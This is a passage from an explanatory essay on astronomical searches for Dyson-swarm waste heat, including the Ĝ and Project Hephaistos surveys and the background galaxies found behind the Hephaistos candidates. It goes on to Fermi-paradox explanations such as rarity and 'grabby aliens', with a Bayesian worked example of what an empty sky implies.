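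Griffith, Wright and colleagues (2015) carried out the first large search, which covered about 100,000 galaxies, roughly 1,000 times as many as the only earlier one. In *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, they began with 202,851 extended infrared sources, removed artefacts and foreground objects, and inspected the reddest by eye. They concluded that no civilisation in these galaxies turns more than 85 percent of the starlight into mid-infrared heat. Only 50 galaxies were bright enough in the infrared for a civilisation to be converting more than 50 percent. These limits are loose because warm dust glows at the same wavelengths. Dust would satisfactorily explain the infrared heat from five unusual spiral galaxies, which equalled 17 to 26 percent of their starlight.

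A newer survey gives much lower figures. Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026), in *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, studied 19,617 nearby galaxies and treated all the light at the two longer wavelengths as possible waste heat. For 300-kelvin swarms, the typical upper limit was 1.8 percent of the starlight of a galaxy like the Milky Way. If N galaxies show no detection, the largest share f that could still host a civilisation, with 95 percent confidence, comes from

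**(1 − f)^N = 0.05, so f ≈ 3 ÷ N**

For the whole sample, this bound is about one galaxy in 6,500. But for each level of waste heat, Huang and colleagues count only the galaxies whose infrared light is below that level. For waste heat equal to 21 percent of the Milky Way's starlight, their published bound implies that they counted about 18,600 galaxies and left out roughly 1,000. Any galaxy with a civilisation emitting that much waste heat would be among the 1,000. The bound therefore holds only if dust, young stars or black holes explain the infrared light from all of those galaxies, which is likely but can't be confirmed with this method.

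Modelling each galaxy in detail avoids this problem. Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in the fifth paper of the *Ĝ* series, fitted the light of 129 galaxies at 24 wavelengths with a model of their stars, gas, dust and central black holes, then tested whether adding Dyson swarms improved the fit. A swarm should add as much infrared power as it removes from the starlight. Dust does this too, but it also reddens the light from glowing gas, whereas swarms around individual stars would not.

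Researchers tested a method for detecting swarms that capture starlight by adding simulated swarms of different sizes to galaxy data, 1,419 cases in all. In quiet galaxies, which form few new stars, the method could detect swarms that captured as little as 4 to 5 percent of the starlight. The data from all 129 real galaxies could be explained without a swarm. For quiet galaxies without a bright central black hole, the typical upper limit on the share of starlight captured was below 0.3 percent. Because the sample is small, up to 2.6 percent of galaxies could still have swarms that capture a quarter of their light.

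Other searches cover different kinds of civilisation. Chen and Garrett (2021), in *Searching for Kardashev Type III civilisations from High q-Value Sources*, compared infrared with radio emission in 16,367 sources. The two normally rise together, but waste heat would raise only the infrared. Four sources stood out, and two remained possible hosts because astronomers knew little about them. In 2016, Brian Lacki looked for galaxies wrapped in screens only slightly warmer than the sky, the best arrangement for a heat engine. Curtis and colleagues report that he found none in data covering about three million galaxies. His result excludes only completely enclosed galaxies.

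In a galaxy as bright as the Milky Way, even the best of these limits, 0.3 percent of the starlight, equals the output of about 90 million Suns. A civilisation could therefore have tens of millions of complete Dyson swarms in such a galaxy without being detected.

### Seven candidates near the Sun

Dyson swarms around single stars are easier to detect when they are nearby. *Project Hephaistos I* (2022), the first paper from a search based in Uppsala, set upper limits on the share of Milky Way stars that could have partial swarms. In the most favourable case, the limit was about one star in 100,000.

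The second paper, *Project Hephaistos* (Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2024), looked for individual candidates among about five million stars within 1,000 light-years. About 320,000 of them had clean detections at both 12 and 22 micrometres. The team compared these with 220,745 models of stars surrounded by swarms at 100 to 700 kelvin that captured at least 10 percent of the starlight. About 11,000 stars matched a model well. A neural network then removed those in dusty nebulae, and further checks, including inspection by eye, left seven. All were red dwarfs, small dim stars that rarely have so much warm dust.

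Other astronomers soon suspected that the infrared glow came from dusty galaxies far behind the stars. WISE blurs together objects within about 6 arcseconds of each other at 12 micrometres and 12 arcseconds at 22, so a galaxy behind a star could make the star itself appear to glow. One arcsecond is the width of a coin seen from five kilometres away. In *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates* (2024), Ren, Garrett and Siemion reported radio sources close to three of the seven candidates and calculated that such galaxies could probably account for all seven. Their sharper images of the source near candidate G, published in *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere* (2025), confirmed that the source was a distant galaxy with an active black hole.

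The James Webb Space Telescope observed two more Dyson sphere candidates in 2025. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in the fourth *Project Hephaistos* paper, report a galaxy about one arcsecond from each star. At 15 micrometres, one star supplies only about 2 percent of the light and the other about 10 percent. A real swarm would be far too close to its star for the telescope to separate the two. Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, checked older images of the other candidates.

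| Candidate | What follow-up found |
|---|---|
| A | A radio source nearby, probably a galaxy |
| B | Strong evidence of contamination, including a radio source |
| C | Strong evidence of contamination, including a faint neighbour 3.5 arcseconds away |
| D | A background galaxy, seen by the Webb telescope |
| E | A background galaxy, seen by the Webb telescope |
| F | No contaminating object so far |
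| G | A background galaxy with an active black hole |

Older images of candidate F show no clear contamination, but this is only weak evidence that F is an exception, because the older images of D and E showed none either and the Webb telescope found a galaxy behind each. The same applies to candidate I, one of three newer candidates that Ren and colleagues also examined.

The original team considered chance alignments but underestimated them, which gave it false confidence. A suitable galaxy should lie within 3.25 arcseconds of about one star in 83,000. The team applied this rate to the roughly 200,000 stars that WISE detected at the longer wavelengths and got two or three alignments. Zackrisson and colleagues now point out that some stars may have entered that group only because a galaxy behind them supplied the infrared light. Among all five million stars, the same rate gives about 60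 alignments. Later checks would have removed many of these, so 60 is too high for the final list.

The search could detect only very powerful civilisations. Ten percent of the light of a typical candidate star is about 10²⁴ watts, and humanity would have to double its power use 36 times to reach that. A planet with all its land covered in solar panels, as in the earlier estimate for the Earth, would be nearly 200 million times too dim to detect.

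### Other explanations for the same silence

There may be almost no other civilisations to find. Sandberg, the nanotechnology researcher Eric Drexler and Ord argued in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) that the paradox comes from multiplying single best guesses for uncertain quantities. Their example is a galaxy of 100 billion stars in which a civilisation has to pass nine hurdles, each with a probability of one in ten. On average 100 civilisations would arise, and the chance of none would be negligible. If each probability is instead unknown and equally likely to be anything from zero to 0.2, the average is still 100, but the chance of an empty galaxy rises to about 21 percent, because a few very low values are enough to make even one civilisation unlikely.

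"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) uses ranges for the terms of the Drake equation that reflect actual scientific uncertainty. It finds a 53 to 99.6 percent probability that humanity is alone in the Galaxy, and a 39 to 85 percent probability that it is alone in the observable universe. Much of this result comes from uncertainty about the origin of life, so better knowledge could change it a great deal. On current knowledge, the absence of visible civilisations should not be surprising.

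Expanding civilisations might also exist but be too far away to see. Hanson, Daniel Martin, Calvin McCarter and Jonathan Paulson developed this "grabby aliens" model in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021). They assume that life must pass several very unlikely steps before it produces a civilisation. With n such steps, the chance of success by time t grows as tⁿ, so with six steps a planet that stays habitable twice as long has 64 times the chance. Since many small stars will shine for trillions of years, most civilisations should then appear long after today, which makes humanity look strangely early. They explain this by proposing that expanding civilisations will fill the universe and leave no room for later ones to arise.

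Such civilisations would be hard to see because fast expansion follows closely behind its own light. If a civilisation starts D light-years away and spreads at a fraction v of light speed, observers can see it before it arrives for

**years of warning = D × (1/v − 1)**

If we ignore the expansion of space, a civilisation that started a billion light-years away and spread at half the speed of light would be visible for a billion years before it arrived. At 90 percent of the speed of light, it would be visible for only 110 million years. Observers in most places that the fastest expanders had not yet reached would therefore see no sign of them.

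Hanson and his coauthors estimate that expanding civilisations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe's volume and could meet humanity's descendants in 200 million to 2 billion years. These figures depend on the unlikely steps, on small stars having habitable planets, and on humanity's date of origin being typical. The model also limits how many quiet civilisations there can be. Even one other could have been active in the Milky Way's history only if fewer than about one in 10,000 quiet civilisations become expanders.

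Ćirković's city-states offer another explanation, since scattered city-states would not change how a galaxy looks. Each would use all of its star's output and so be bright in the infrared, but existing searches have not ruled them out. If one star in 100,000 had a swarm, the Milky Way would contain at least a million swarms.

| Explanation | Other civilisations in the Galaxy | Finding that would support it |
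|---|---|---|
| All turn inward | Possibly many | Radio leakage that starts and then stops at many stars |
| Civilisations are rare | Probably none | Evidence that life or intelligence almost never begins |
| Expanders are far away | Few or none | Huge altered regions among distant galaxies |
| City-states are efficient and stay at home | Possibly many | Waste heat from scattered single stars |

### How little an empty sky reveals

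Bayes' rule shows how far the silence should change anyone's mind. For two competing hypotheses,

**new odds = old odds × (chance of an empty sky under the first ÷ chance under the second)**

Suppose, for illustration, that someone begins with a 10 percent probability that civilisations are common and turn inward, 40 percent that they are rare, and 50 percent that they are common and many expand visibly. If civilisations are rare, we would almost certainly see no sign of others. Seeing none would be slightly less likely if they are common and turn inward, because a young civilisation might leak signals or an exception might expand into space.

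| Hypothesis | Before looking | Chance of an empty sky | After looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common, all turn inward | 10% | 95% | 19% |
| Rare | 40% | 99% | 80% |
| Common, many expand visibly | 50% | 1% | 1% |

The silence nearly doubles the probability of the inward hypothesis, which may be why it seems to support Smart. But all of that gain comes from the third hypothesis becoming much less probable, and the probability of the rarity hypothesis rises by about the same proportion. The odds of inward against rare were 1 to 4 before the observations and are 1 to 4.2 after them.

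The result depends on how strictly civilisations follow the trend. If there were a 70 percent chance that at least one had broken away and become visible, the chance of an empty sky under the inward hypothesis would be 30 percent, and the hypothesis's probability would fall to 7 percent. Smart can avoid this drop by claiming that practically no civilisation ever breaks away, but such a strong claim should start with a lower probability.

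Other evidence could better distinguish the two hypotheses. Suppose astronomers found that life had begun independently on several nearby planets, and that this discovery was five times as likely if civilisations are common as if they are rare. The odds would move from 4.2 to 1 against the inward hypothesis to about 1.2 to 1 in its favour. But if the unlikely step is the origin of intelligence rather than of life, finding microbes would hardly change the odds.
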